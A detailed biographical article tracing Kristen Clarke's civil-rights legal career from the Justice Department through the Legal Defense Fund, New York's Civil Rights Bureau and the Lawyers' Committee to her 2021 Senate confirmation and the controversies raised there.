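# Kristen Clarke: from civil-rights lawyer to Assistant Attorney General for Civil Rights

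## Education and first posts as a lawyer, to 2011

Kristen Clarke is an American civil-rights lawyer who headed the Civil Rights Division of the US Department of Justice from May 2021 to January 2025. She had joined the same Division as a new law graduate in 2000. Between those two posts she worked for two non-profit legal organisations and a state attorney general. In order, her posts are:

- 2000–2006: trial attorney, then prosecutor, in the Civil Rights Division
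- 2006–2011: lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (the Legal Defense Fund), a civil-rights law organisation separate from the NAACP itself
- 2011–2015: head of the Civil Rights Bureau in the New York State Attorney General's office
- 2016–2021: president and executive director of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which had named her to the post in 2015
- 2021–2025: Assistant Attorney General for Civil Rights, the head of the Division
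- 2026: general counsel of the NAACP, the civil-rights membership organisation

### The Division and its head

Congress created the Civil Rights Division in 1957. It has eleven sections, each with its own field, such as voting, housing, employment or criminal cases (Holder, Gerson, Yates and colleagues, 2021, *Bipartisan Letter of Support from Former Senior Justice Department Officials*). The Division enforces the federal statutes that forbid discrimination by race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and some other grounds. It can sue a city, a landlord or an employer and ask a judge to order a change, and it can prosecute individuals, such as a police officer who beats a prisoner. It also negotiates settlements and gives legal advice, but its main tools are lawsuits and prosecutions, according to *Nomination of Kristen M. Clarke as Assistant Attorney General* (Rich, Yeomans, Landsberg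 and colleagues, 2021).

Those thirteen signers were former career attorneys of the Division. One of them, Joseph Rich, worked there from 1968 to 2005, under eight presidents. Career attorneys investigate complaints, recommend whether to sue or prosecute, and try the cases, and they usually stay when a new president takes office. Most had planned to stay after the 2024 election too, according to a letter by former Division staff (Justice Connection, 2025), but about 75 percent of the attorneys then left. The Assistant Attorney General, who heads the Division, is a political appointee whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and a new president normally picks someone else.

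Much of the power of the Civil Rights Division's head lies in choosing cases, because no office has enough lawyers to pursue every violation. In *United States Senator Mike Lee Questions for the Record*, her written answers to the Senate in 2021, Clarke cited the Supreme Court's view that an agency must judge where its resources are best spent. The same answers show the limits of the job. The head's policies have to fit those of the Attorney General, and Clarke promised to take guidance from the Division's career professionals on individual matters.

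### Preclearance

Until 2013 the job also carried a veto over changes to election rules in much of the South and in some places elsewhere. In an ordinary voting-rights suit, voters challenge a rule after it has been adopted. They have to find a lawyer and prove discrimination, and elections may go ahead under the rule in the meantime. Under Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, a covered state, county or town had to get approval before it could enforce any change to its voting rules, from a new congressional map to a moved polling place. This procedure, called preclearance, required it to show that the change had no discriminatory purpose and would not leave minority voters worse off. It could make that case to a three-judge federal court in Washington, but nearly all jurisdictions chose the cheaper route of sending the change to the Attorney General, who had sixty days to object. If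 the Justice Department asked for more information, the sixty days began again when the answer arrived.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Voting Determination Letter* (2005) to officials acting for Delhi, a town in north-eastern Louisiana, illustrates the pace of review. Delhi had submitted a redistricting plan drawn up in 2003, which it could not lawfully use while the Department reviewed it. The Department asked for more information that December and received it fourteen months later, on 22 February 2005. It considered the answer alongside census data and comments from other interested parties, and replied on 25 April.

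Section 4(b) determined which places needed preclearance. Its formula covered places that had used a literacy test or similar device and where fewer than half of voting-age residents had registered or voted in the 1964 presidential election. Later amendments added the elections of 1968 and 1972. In 2006, Congress renewed preclearance for another 25 years without changing those dates, and the lawsuits that Clarke later worked on were largely about that choice.

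### Education and six years at the Division

In *Kristen Clarke Opening Statement*, Clarke (2021) traced her choice of career to a school trip. In her junior year at Choate Rosemary Hall, a private school in Connecticut, a teacher drove the class to a Hartford courthouse to hear arguments in *Sheff v. O'Neill*, a suit over the racial isolation of Hartford's schoolchildren. The Connecticut Supreme Court ruled for the children in 1996. Clarke had never been inside a courtroom, and said she knew from then on that she wanted to be a civil-rights attorney. She was speaking to senators who were about to vote on her nomination, so she may have polished the story, but it is consistent with her first job.

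Clarke graduated from Harvard in 1997, after a term as president of its Black Students Association, and from Columbia Law School in 2000. She has said she turned down corporate firms to join the Justice Department through the Attorney General's Honors Program, which hires new law graduates for career posts. She stayed six years, most of them under President George W. Bush.

Clarke began in the Voting Section, where she worked on voting-rights and redistricting cases. Besides handling preclearance, lawyers there could sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which forbids racially discriminatory voting rules in every state and also lets private voters sue. She then moved to the Criminal Section, where she prosecuted police misconduct, hate crimes and human trafficking, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center (2021), a liberal legal group that drew on her Senate questionnaire.

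These prosecutions are hard to win. To convict a police officer under the main federal statute, the government must prove that the officer wilfully violated someone's constitutional rights; proving that the force was excessive is not enough. Under the main hate-crime law of those years, prosecutors had to prove both that the attacker had a racial or religious motive and that the attack happened because the victim was doing one of several protected activities, such as attending a public school or eating in a restaurant. Congress did not drop the second requirement for racial attacks until 2009, after Clarke had left. The trafficking law was new, as an act of October 2000 had widened the crime of forced labour to cover threats and schemes that stop short of physical violence.

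How well Clarke did this work is difficult to judge from outside, because the sources clearly establish its range but not her share in any particular result. NPR's *Kristen Clarke's Civil Rights Record Led Her To Barrier-Breaking DOJ Nomination* (2021) credited her with dozens of prosecutions. In written answers to the Senate, she mentioned serving for a time as a Special Assistant United States Attorney, a lawyer on assignment to a local federal prosecutor's office. She said in her opening statement that the job took her to Tensas Parish, Louisiana, and Clarksdale, Mississippi, but named no case in either place. Rich and colleagues, writing to support her confirmation, vouched for her legal ability, also without naming a case.

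### The Legal Defense Fund

In 2006 Clarke moved to the Legal Defense Fund and returned to voting law. As a private organisation, the Fund could sue on behalf of voters, comment to the Justice Department on pending preclearance requests, and ask courts for permission to join other people's cases, but it could not prosecute anyone or block a voting change itself. Clarke worked on cases in court and testified on redistricting and election reform before Congress, state legislatures and the federal Election Assistance Commission. Her remarks in these years about two Justice Department cases, against the Mississippi party official Ike Brown and the New Black Panther Party, came up again at her 2021 confirmation.

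Clarke was co-director of the Fund's Political Participation Group, its voting-rights team, from July 2010 to August 2011. The Constitutional Accountability Center took these dates from her questionnaire. Holder and colleagues date the appointment to 2006, the year she joined the Fund, but the questionnaire is the better authority.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Cases for Kristen M. Clarke* lists her as an attorney for the plaintiffs in *Scott v. Schedler*, which began in federal court in Louisiana in 2011. The plaintiffs argued that Louisiana was failing to offer voter registration at the offices where people apply for public assistance, as the National Voter Registration Act of 1993 requires. The trial judge agreed in 2013, and an appeals court later upheld part of the ruling. By then Clarke had been in New York for some time.

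The Fund's larger task was to defend preclearance. Days after Congress renewed it in 2006, Northwest Austin Municipal Utility District Number One, a small district in Texas, sued. The district had an elected board and no record of discrimination, but because Texas was a covered state, it needed federal approval even to move a polling place. It asked for an exemption, which the Act calls a "bailout", and argued that if it could not have one, Section 5 was unconstitutional. The Fund joined the case to defend the law, and Clarke was one of its lawyers. A lower court rejected both claims in 2008.

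In 2009 the Supreme Court avoided deciding whether Section 5 was constitutional by reading the bailout provision broadly enough to include the district. Preclearance survived, but Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for eight of the nine justices, warned that current needs had to justify the Act's burdens on states, and that its unequal treatment of them had to match where the problem now was. Congress had four years to respond by revising the formula but did not do so.

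### *Shelby County v. Holder*

Shelby County, a mostly white suburban county south of Birmingham, Alabama, sued the Attorney General in 2010. It claimed that Congress had exceeded its powers in 2006 by renewing Section 5 and the old coverage formula, and it asked the court to strike down both nationwide. This time the county was ineligible for a bailout, because the Department had objected to a voting change there within the previous ten years.

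The objection concerned Calera, a small city in the county. In 2008 Calera redrew its council districts and cut the Black share of voters in its only majority-Black district from about 70 percent to about 30. The Department refused preclearance. Calera held the election anyway, and Ernest Montgomery, the only Black council member, lost his seat. After the Department went to court, the city had to vote again under a different system, and Montgomery won. He and other Black residents then joined the *Shelby County* case as defendants alongside the government, represented by the Legal Defense Fund. Clarke represented them, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Kristen Clarke* (2025) records that she presented oral argument in the district court. Her clients mattered to the defence because their city was an example of what preclearance had stopped three years earlier in the county that was suing.

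The rest of the defence relied on the record Congress had gathered before the renewal. In *Statement of ACLU President Nadine Strossen*, Strossen told a congressional subcommittee that the Department had made more than 1,000 objections under Section 5 since 1982. *Louisiana VRA Report*, a study on the Legal Defense Fund's website, described attempts to dilute Black votes in the state as commonplace since 1982 and said that white officials often refused to give the Department basic information. Advocates of renewal wrote both documents. The Department reviewed many thousands of changes a year, however, and by the end was objecting to well under one percent of them. Opponents took that as a sign the danger had passed. The law's defenders replied that officials do not submit their worst plans when they know somebody will check them.

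Judge John Bates upheld the law in September 2011, finding sufficient evidence of recent discrimination. NPR reasonably counted this as a win for Clarke, although she had left the Fund the month before. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed 2–1 in 2012. Judge Stephen Williams dissented because he thought the coverage formula was a poor fit, since several covered states had better recent records than some uncovered states.

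In June 2013 the Supreme Court reversed, by five votes to four. Roberts again wrote the opinion. He considered preclearance an extraordinary measure because it made some states, but not others, ask federal permission to change their own laws, and he wrote that only exceptional conditions could justify it. Such conditions had existed in 1965, when about 19 percent of Black adults in Alabama were registered to vote, against 69 percent of white adults. By 2004 the gap was less than one percentage point. Yet the formula still sorted states by literacy tests that Congress had banned long ago and by turnout figures some forty years old. The majority accepted that voting discrimination still existed, but held that the thousands of pages of newer evidence did not justify the formula because Congress had not used that evidence to write it. The Court struck down Section 4(b) and invited Congress to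 write a new formula based on current conditions.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, argued that this was the wrong test. Because the Fifteenth Amendment gives Congress the power to enforce its ban on racial discrimination in voting, she wrote, the Court should have asked only whether the renewal was a rational use of that power. She argued that the formula, though old, still picked out the right places, and cited a study showing that the covered areas held less than a quarter of the country's population but accounted for 56 percent of the successful Section 2 suits since 1982. She also pointed to Calera. She credited preclearance itself with part of the improvement in registration, and compared ending it to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet.

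The majority and the dissent mostly agreed on the facts that Clarke and her colleagues had worked to establish. The dissent considered evidence of continuing discrimination in the covered places enough to sustain the law, but the majority thought it largely irrelevant once the formula itself was out of date.

The Court did not strike down Section 5, but without a formula it applied to almost nobody. Within hours, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter-identification law that had failed preclearance. In her written answers in 2021, Clarke would not say that the case was wrongly decided, only that the outcome "did not vindicate my prior clients' interests" and that she would follow it. Congress has not passed a new formula. In the spring of 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Louisiana's congressional map in *Louisiana v. Callais*, and critics, including Clarke, say the decision gutted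 Section 2 as well. *A Return to Jim Crow?* (Democracy Now!, 2026) reported that by May, Tennessee had redrawn its map to break up its only majority-Black district.

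## New York's Civil Rights Bureau and the Lawyers' Committee, 2011 to 2021

In September 2011, a month after leaving the Legal Defense Fund, Clarke became head of the Civil Rights Bureau under New York's Attorney General, Eric Schneiderman. At the Fund, she had needed a client, and usually an open lawsuit, to make an opponent hand over documents. As bureau chief, she could subpoena a company's records before suing it, and could sue in the name of the people of New York without waiting for a victim to come forward. She gave up both powers in January 2016 to run the Lawyers' Committee, a non-profit founded in 1963 to bring private lawyers into civil-rights cases. Its president has to find clients, persuade law firms to work for them unpaid, and raise money for the rest of the work.

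### How a Bureau case ran

The Bureau brings civil cases to enforce federal, state and local anti-discrimination laws and looks for patterns of discrimination, according to the New York Attorney General's job advertisement *Assistant Attorney General* (2019). Most of its cases under Clarke never reached a judge. The case against Party City, a party-supplies chain with 49 stores in the state, was typical.

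At a Manhattan job fair in 2013, a Party City human-resources manager said that the company would not hire anyone with a felony conviction. The Attorney General's office learned of the remark but would not tell Newsday (2014) how. New York employers may reject an applicant because of a conviction, but they must first weigh factors such as how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and whether it is relevant to the job. A blanket ban is therefore illegal. The Bureau opened an investigation that September, interviewed witnesses and subpoenaed the company's hiring records. These included 440 applications, over two years, from people who had disclosed a criminal record or declined to answer the question. From that group, Party City had hired four people with felony convictions, all part-time. The Bureau gave no hiring rate for other applicants for comparison, but it also found that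 before the subpoena the company had not retained anyone with a criminal record in a full-time or management job.

The two sides settled in October 2014 with an assurance of discontinuance, an agreement in which the state drops its case in return for promised changes. Unlike a consent decree, it needs no judge's approval, but if the company breaks it, the state can use the breach in court as initial proof that the company broke the law. Under the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* for Party City, the company took the criminal-record question off its application form, agreed to reconsider people with records who had applied in the previous two years, and had to report to the Bureau every six months. It paid $95,000 to the state and nothing to the rejected applicants, and it neither admitted nor denied the findings.

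### Redlining and the Evans Bank case

Lenders redline when they avoid neighbourhoods because of the residents' race or national origin. In its *Report on Inquiry into Redlining in Buffalo, New York* (2021), the state's banking regulator, the Department of Financial Services, traced the practice in the city to the 1930s. That decade, a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, graded neighbourhoods partly by race, on colour-coded maps that ran from green ("safe") to red ("hazardous"). In Buffalo the agency marked down one small district, 95 percent Black, partly for its "type of occupant". Scholars still disagree about how much private lenders used the maps.

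Congress outlawed redlining in the Fair Housing Act of 1968, and lenders now rarely refuse openly to lend in a whole district. In American Banker's *Redlining Cases Persist as Banks Adjust to Postcrisis World*, the lawyer Warren Traiger said that modern claims concern things like where a bank opens branches and advertises. The sociologist Gregory Squires thought lenders were probably not discriminating on purpose, and blamed policies that look harmless, such as a minimum loan size.

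The Bureau took a harsher view of Evans Bank, a small bank based in Hamburg, south of Buffalo. After months of failed settlement talks, the state sued it in federal court on 2 September 2014. The New York Attorney General's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2014) accused Evans of intentional discrimination since at least 2009. The main exhibit was the bank's own map of its "Trade Area", the territory where it sought business. The area included nearly all of Buffalo's mostly white suburbs, but inside the city its boundary ran along Main Street and excluded the East Side, where every majority-Black neighbourhood in Buffalo lies. More than 75 percent of the city's Black residents lived in the excluded part. In Cheektowaga, the next suburb to the east, the boundary followed a motorway and again excluded the Black neighbourhoods.

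The map affected who could borrow. Evans Community Solutions, a mortgage product with flexible lending rules, was open only to buyers in listed census tracts. None of those tracts were on the East Side, so a buyer there could not get the mortgage, however good their credit. All the bank's branches were in majority-white tracts. The bank advertised in suburban weeklies and a newspaper for the Polish community, but the Bureau found no advertising in Black newspapers.

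From 2009 to 2012 Evans received 1,114 mortgage applications in the Buffalo area:

| Applications | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From Black applicants | 4 | 0.36% |
| For East Side properties, applicants of any race | 8 | 0.72% |
| From Black applicants for East Side properties | 1 | 0.09% |

Other banks with a branch in the city drew such applications at several times the rate. The state calculated that the gap exceeded two standard deviations, which would happen by chance less than about one time in twenty. Hardly any Black borrowers applied to Evans, as one would expect if a bank neither advertised to them nor opened branches near them. The figures do not show that Evans turned down qualified Black borrowers.

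It was harder to prove that Evans had meant to exclude them, because a bank that had started in a country town twenty miles away might have drawn its territory around its branches without thinking about race. As evidence of intent, the state pointed out that the Trade Area included parts of Buffalo with incomes and other economic indicators similar to the East Side's. The state also argued that, whatever the bank's motive, its policies were unlawful because they harmed Black residents more than others without a good business reason. In June 2015, while the case was pending, the Supreme Court confirmed in another case that plaintiffs can bring this kind of claim, called disparate impact, under the Fair Housing Act.

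Evans denied all the allegations. Its chief executive, David Nasca, called them "without any merit" and said the bank had a long history of satisfying federal regulators on fair lending (Glynn, 2014, *Evans Bank parent faces suit alleging redlining*). The bank had already set aside $1 million for the dispute.

The bank settled a year later for $825,000, according to the Attorney General's announcement, which RealEstateRama (2015) reprinted. Of this, $475,000 went to city programmes for home ownership and affordable housing, $200,000 to advertising aimed at the excluded areas, $100,000 to grants and other subsidies for borrowers there, and $50,000 to the state for its costs. Evans had widened its Trade Area to all of Erie and Niagara counties after the state sued, and the settlement required it to keep the wider area, drop its minimum loan size, train its staff and report to the Attorney General.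 No court ruled on whether the map was illegal, and the bank's lawyer, Dennis Vacco, a former state attorney general, said in WBFO's *Bank settlement could fuel housing rehab on East Side* (2015) that Evans had never admitted wrongdoing and had settled to avoid further legal costs.

The bank's later lending is better evidence of what the case achieved. Between 2016 and 2019, Evans made 12.8 percent of its Buffalo-area mortgages in majority-minority census tracts, compared with 4.5 percent for the market as a whole. That was the highest share among the 22 larger lenders that the New York State Department of Financial Services compared. Evans also lent to minority borrowers at well above the average rate. These tracts don't exactly match the East Side area in the complaint, so the figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, but the change is too large to be explained by that difference.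 The Department, which had no part in the lawsuit, attributed the change partly to the enforcement case. The case had less effect on the city than on the bank, because Evans is a small lender whose 167 loans in those tracts were about 4 percent of the total.

### The other New York settlements

Five Star Bank settled in January 2015 without a lawsuit, after an investigation that began in November 2012. Until September 2013, its lending area included most of Rochester's surroundings but not the city itself, and none of its 19 branches in the area was in the city. It also refused loans of $75,000 or less on seven of its twelve mortgage products. According to National Mortgage Professional's *New York AG Reaches Agreement With Five Star Bank* (2015), homes in the area's mostly minority neighbourhoods generally sold for less than that, so the rule, though race-neutral on its face, shut out many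 buyers there. Five Star agreed to spend $500,000 on discounted loans and $250,000 on marketing, pay the state $150,000, open two branches in or near minority neighbourhoods, and accept three years of monitoring. It admitted no wrongdoing. In 2016–2019, only Evans made a larger share of its Buffalo-area loans in majority-minority tracts.

The department stores Barneys and Macy's settled in August 2014 over claims that their security staff singled out minority shoppers. Fortune (2014) reported that Barneys paid $525,000 after a nine-month investigation, which began after two Black customers said the store had falsely accused them of credit-card fraud. Macy's paid $650,000. KSL reported that the Bureau had been investigating Macy's since February 2013 and had collected complaints from 18 customers. According to the Associated Press' *Macy's To Pay $650,000 In Shopper-Profiling Probe* (2014),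 Macy's agreed to report on its compliance for three years and to post a customers' bill of rights in its New York stores, but maintained that its policies already banned profiling.

In October 2013 the Bureau subpoenaed the Syracuse school district after parents and community leaders complained about suspensions. That December the superintendent conceded that there had probably been violations, according to WRVO's *Syracuse school district's disciplinary policies under investigation* (2013). The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* for the district, announced in July 2014, reported that schools had suspended 30 percent of all pupils at least once in 2012–13 and that, the year before, they had sent home 25 percent of Black pupils and 12 percent of white pupils. That gap does not prove that staff punished the same conduct differently, but Black pupils were also twice as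 likely to be disciplined for "Other Disruptive Incidents", a vague category that leaves a lot to a teacher's judgement. The procedural failures were easier to prove. One high school had given parents the written notice required by state law in fewer than a fifth of its suspensions.

The district neither admitted nor denied the findings. It accepted an independent monitor for four years, at a cost of $147,000 a year, according to the Syracuse New Times. As the agreement neared its end, WRVO reported that the share of Black pupils sent home had fallen to 10 percent, still higher than for any other group. NCC News found that suspension rates at four of the city's high schools were at a ten-year low, though all four were among the fifty highest in upstate New York.

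Clarke also set up a Religious Rights Unit in the Bureau, which won settlements from employers on behalf of staff who keep the Jewish Sabbath, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center. State law protected these workers more strongly than federal law did, because it required an employer who refused to rearrange shifts to show that doing so would cause significant expense or difficulty. Federal courts at the time excused the employer if the change would impose more than a minor cost.

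Some cases brought money to the people harmed. After the state shut down two large immigration-services organisations for fraud in 2013, it set up a $2.2 million fund for their customers.

Clarke can fairly take credit for running the programme, though less for any single negotiation. The Five Star, Macy's, Party City and Syracuse investigations all opened and settled while she was chief, but staff lawyers ran the cases day to day. On Evans, they were Mayur Saxena, the lead counsel, and Jessica Attie. Clarke supervised them and appears on the complaint as bureau chief. She reported to Alvin Bragg, who headed the office's Social Justice Division. Schneiderman, as Attorney General, held the power to sue, announced the settlements and supplied the quotations. *AG Schneiderman Announces Settlement With Major Retailer to End Ban On Hiring* lists Clarke among the people who handled a similar hiring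 case.

### The Lawyers' Committee

Some of Clarke's work at the Lawyers' Committee continued what she had done in New York. In January 2016, her first month, the organisation launched a project on barriers to education for students with criminal histories, and in April it began a nationwide inquiry into landlords who reject every applicant with a record. The problem was similar to the one at Party City, but Clarke could no longer subpoena files.

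Under Clarke, the organisation took part in about 200 cases, according to her Senate questionnaire, as cited by the Constitutional Accountability Center. The figure includes friend-of-the-court briefs, in which an outside group offers arguments in somebody else's case, so it is a better measure of the organisation's range than of its victories. In 2019, for instance, the organisation helped file a brief for 57 organisations in the Supreme Court cases on whether federal law protects gay and transgender employees. As president, Clarke was also the organisation's public voice, and an article she wrote for *Newsweek* in 2020 about police budgets became an issue at her confirmation.

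The organisation's best-known service, the Election Protection hotline, was more than a decade old when Clarke arrived. Voters who find their names missing from the register, or their polling place shut, can call 866-OUR-VOTE. Volunteers, many of them lawyers or law students, explain the rules and contact local officials. If many callers report the same problem in one place, lawyers can ask a judge to intervene, for example by extending polling hours. Because the group has no investigative powers, the hotline also helps it learn of violations and find clients while there is still time to act.

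In the summer of 2020, cuts at the Postal Service slowed deliveries while the pandemic was leading millions of people to vote by mail. The Lawyers' Committee sued Postmaster General Louis DeJoy in August on behalf of the National Urban League and other groups. That month DeJoy promised to suspend the changes until after the election, and in September several federal judges hearing suits by states and other plaintiffs ordered the Service to undo them. The Lawyers' Committee can claim only part of the credit because many others were making the same case.

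### Taylor Dumpson's suit

Clarke's organisation also launched the James Byrd Jr. Center to Stop Hate, named after a Black man whom three white men murdered in Texas in 1998 by dragging him behind a truck. One of its cases concerned Taylor Dumpson, the first Black woman to lead the student government at American University in Washington. On her first full day in office, in May 2017, somebody hung bananas from nooses around the campus, some marked with the initials of her Black sorority. Andrew Anglin, who ran the neo-Nazi website *Daily Stormer*, then published her name and picture with links to social-media accounts. He urged readers to "troll storm" her, and racist messages followed.

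The Lawyers' Committee sued Anglin, his company and two of the people who had sent messages. Insults are often protected speech, so the suit had to show some other legal wrong. One claim relied on public accommodation law, which guarantees equal use of places such as shops, hotels and restaurants. The District of Columbia's Human Rights Act also applies it to universities. Such claims are normally brought against an owner who turns somebody away. Dumpson's lawyers argued that outsiders could also break the law online if they targeted her because of her race and sex and frightened her so badly that she could no longer use the campus as other students did.

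One of the senders settled in 2018, agreeing to apologise, renounce white supremacy, go into counselling and do community service. The others never answered the suit, and in August 2019 Judge Rosemary Collyer ordered them to pay about $600,000 in damages, most of it punitive, plus legal fees. She accepted the public-accommodation theory, and the Lawyers' Committee called the ruling a first for online harassment.

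The organisation announced this as a win, which it legally was, but only by default. When a defendant does not appear, the judge accepts the plaintiff's account of the facts and decides only whether it amounts to a violation. Nobody cross-examined Dumpson or argued that the First Amendment protected Anglin's posts. Anglin had made that argument in a Montana case over another troll storm, where a judge refused to dismiss the suit in 2018, but that case also ended in default. Collyer's ruling does not bind other judges, and a defendant who contests a similar case may yet persuade one to reject the theory. The money was also hard to collect because Anglin was in hiding and owed millions to other plaintiffs. The settlement with the one sender who responded may have changed more behaviour than the judgment did.

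### Metropolitan AME Church

Clarke's last major case at the Lawyers' Committee was against the Proud Boys, a far-right group. On 12 December 2020, after a rally for President Trump in Washington, members of the group tore down a Black Lives Matter sign at Metropolitan African Methodist Episcopal Church, a historic Black congregation. The Lawyers' Committee and the law firm Paul, Weiss, working unpaid, sued the group and its leader, Enrique Tarrio, on 4 January 2021 under local law and a federal statute that protects places of worship and abortion clinics. Three days later, Joe Biden announced Clarke's nomination to the Justice Department, so her successors carried the case through.

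The defendants did not contest the case at trial, and the church won a default judgment in 2023 that reached $2.8 million. This time the defendants had an asset the court could take, the Proud Boys' trademark. In February 2025 a judge gave it to the church and barred the group from selling goods with its name or symbols without the church's consent.

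## The 2021 nomination and Senate vote

Joe Biden's transition team approached Clarke about a Justice Department post in mid-December 2020, according to *Questions for the Record*, her written answers to senators. Biden announced her nomination on 7 January 2021, two weeks before taking office, and the Senate confirmed her on 25 May. Senators argued over whether somebody who had spent ten years as an advocate would enforce the law even-handedly. They hardly disputed her competence. Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee, called her "very controversial" but did not doubt that she was a capable attorney, according to Law & Crime.

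### How a tied committee sent the nomination to the floor

The Judiciary Committee questioned Clarke on 14 April. Members sent her written questions a week later, and she answered them on 26 April. On 13 May the committee split 11–11, with every Democrat for her and every Republican against. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2021), four of those Republicans voted the same day for another Biden nominee, Todd Kim, whom the committee approved 15–7 for the Justice Department's environment division.

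A tied vote normally fails, which would have left Clarke's nomination stuck in committee. Each party held fifty Senate seats that year, so the committees were evenly divided and ties were likely. Fox News reported that the party leaders, Chuck Schumer and Mitch McConnell, had therefore agreed on a way to resolve them. Under their agreement, Senate Resolution 27, Schumer could ask the full Senate to take a nomination away from a tied committee. This step, called discharge, needed only a simple majority and put the nomination on the calendar for a final vote.

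In mid-May the Democrats Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema and the Republicans Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski had still not said how they would vote. Clarke needed two of the four, because Vice President Kamala Harris could break a tie. The motion to discharge passed 50–48 on 18 May with Manchin, Sinema and Collins in favour, as the Congressional Record's *Motion to Discharge* (2021) shows. Murkowski and one Democrat were absent. A week later the Senate confirmed Clarke by 51 votes to 48, and Collins was again the only Republican in favour. The Democrats could have won both votes without her, though they would have needed Harris's tie-breaking vote for the first.

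Clarke was the first woman, and so the first woman of colour, whom the Senate confirmed as Assistant Attorney General for Civil Rights. A Los Angeles Times headline went further and called her the first woman of colour to head the Division at all, but Vanita Gupta, who is Indian American, had led the Division under President Obama in an acting capacity, without Senate confirmation.

### The case for and against

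Clarke's supporters mostly cited her experience. She had worked in the Division as both a voting-rights lawyer and a prosecutor, and had then run a state office with similar duties. In her opening statement, Clarke stressed that she had served in the Division mainly under a Republican president and had learned there to "let the facts lead where they may".

Senator Cory Booker, who had worked with Clarke on a criminal-justice bill, listed her backers in a speech reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Nomination of Kristen M. Clarke* (2021). They included more than 70 former state attorneys general from both parties, the Anti-Defamation League and 69 other Jewish organisations. Sheldon Whitehouse, another Democrat, added two prominent Republicans: Michael Chertoff, who had been George W. Bush's homeland security secretary, and Michael Steele, a former party chairman. The Major Cities Chiefs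 Association and the International Association of Chiefs of Police also supported her, which mattered particularly because the Division investigates police forces.

Whitehouse thought the opposition was really about voting rights. He argued that wealthy donors who paid for campaigns to restrict voting wanted to keep Clarke out of the job. He described in detail how such donors had funded campaigns for judges and for new election laws, but he did not identify any money spent against Clarke.

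Clarke's opponents argued that a partisan could do a lot of damage as head of the Division without misstating the law, because the head decides which violations to pursue. Grassley warned in *Prepared Statement by U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley* (2021) against a return to "the Holder days", when Eric Holder was Obama's Attorney General. McConnell said Clarke's history of statements put her on the "far-left fringe", and Ted Cruz called her one of the most radical nominees ever for any federal post. Mike Lee asked whether she would protect religious conservatives, citing her 2018 remark that a religious-liberty task force would help people "mask their discriminatory goals". Clarke replied that religious freedom and anti-discrimination law can be in tension but need not conflict. Her supporters could also point to the Religious Rights Unit she had set up in New York.

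Nearly all of the opponents' evidence came from things Clarke had said or written outside government, going back to her second year of university.

### The *Crimson* letter

*The Bell Curve*, by the Harvard psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray, came out in the autumn of 1994 and linked race, genes and intelligence. On 28 October The Harvard Crimson (1994), the university's student newspaper, printed a reply from Clarke, then 19 and president of the Black Students Association, and a fellow student, Victoria Kennedy. They offered the book's defenders five "theories and observations" about genetic differences between Black and white people. These included claims that Black infants walk sooner and that most white people cannot produce melanin because their pineal glands have calcified. The fifth was that "Melanin endows Blacks with greater mental, physical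 and spiritual abilities".

These claims are pseudoscience. At the hearing, Senator John Cornyn asked Clarke whether she had been arguing that Black people are genetically superior. She said no and described the passage as satire. In an interview for The Forward's *Biden's Deputy AG touts record on antisemitism*, she said she was fighting one absurd racist theory with another.

There is good evidence that Clarke did not hold these views. The second half of the letter argues instead that racism harms Black children much as abuse does and holds them back at school. That argument would make little sense if differences in achievement came from melanin. On the day the letter appeared, The Harvard Crimson's *Book Sparks Campus Debate* (1994) quoted Clarke as saying that its claims were "not necessarily something we believe". Elie Kaunfer, a leader of the Jewish student organisation Hillel, was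 worried enough to ask her about the letter, and wrote in *Call for Retraction Not Professional* (1994) that Clarke did not share the views. As Kaunfer understood it, her complaint was that people debated racist theories by white scholars but rejected those by Black scholars without considering them.

The evidence for satire is weaker. In The Harvard Crimson's *Clarke Should Retract Statements* (1994), the editors said they had "searched in vain for a hint of irony" and told her to retract the letter and apologise, or resign. Clarke (1994) refused in *Crimson Oversteps Its Bounds*. She did not call the letter satire, and she treated the opposing theories as deserving an answer, writing that *The Bell Curve* should have dealt with them, "particularly those derived by Black scholars". In The Harvard Crimson's *BSA Clarifies Bell Curve Position* (1994), the association's board wrote that anyone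 who dismissed the melanin theories should also dismiss *The Bell Curve*, but it described Clarke's five points as "scientifically-backed".

In 2021, senators asked Clarke for writings from the time showing that the letter was satirical, and she sent them the news report and Kaunfer's letter. Both support her statement that the views were not hers. Kaunfer's account, that Clarke was complaining about double standards, fits what she wrote in 1994 better than the word "satire" does.

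Lee also accused Clarke herself of a double standard. In 2018 civil-rights groups had opposed Ryan Bounds, a Trump nominee for an appeals court, over articles he wrote as a student. Lee asked why the Senate should treat Clarke more leniently. She answered that another organisation's president had signed the letter Lee was quoting. This rebutted the claim that she had written it, but did not answer his question.

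### The invitation to Tony Martin

A few weeks after the *Crimson* letter, the Black Students Association hosted Tony Martin, a Wellesley College professor who had published a book called *The Jewish Onslaught* the year before. Martin was there to discuss *The Bell Curve*, but spent much of the hour describing what he called a Jewish "tradition" of racism. Hillel members handed out a letter of protest at the door. *Martin Speaks At BSA Event* (Beals, 1994) quoted Clarke, who defended Martin that night as an intellectual "who bases his information on indisputable fact".

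The Harvard Crimson (1994) called Clarke "dead wrong" and said it was hypocritical for the leader of an anti-racist group to endorse such views. A reader disagreed in the Crimson's *Martin, Clarke Misunderstood* (1994), writing that Clarke was answering a question about whether the association regretted inviting Martin, and that she was defending the invitation, not his arguments about Jews.

In 2021 Clarke told the Senate that Martin had offered to come, that she had not known about his book at the time, and that by "indisputable fact" she had meant his criticism of *The Bell Curve*. Her account may explain the invitation, but it explains her defence of him less well, because by then Hillel had been handing out a letter about the book and Martin had given his speech. She did not try to justify the defence, and had told The Forward in January that she had been wrong both to host Martin and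 to defend him, and that she completely denounced his views.

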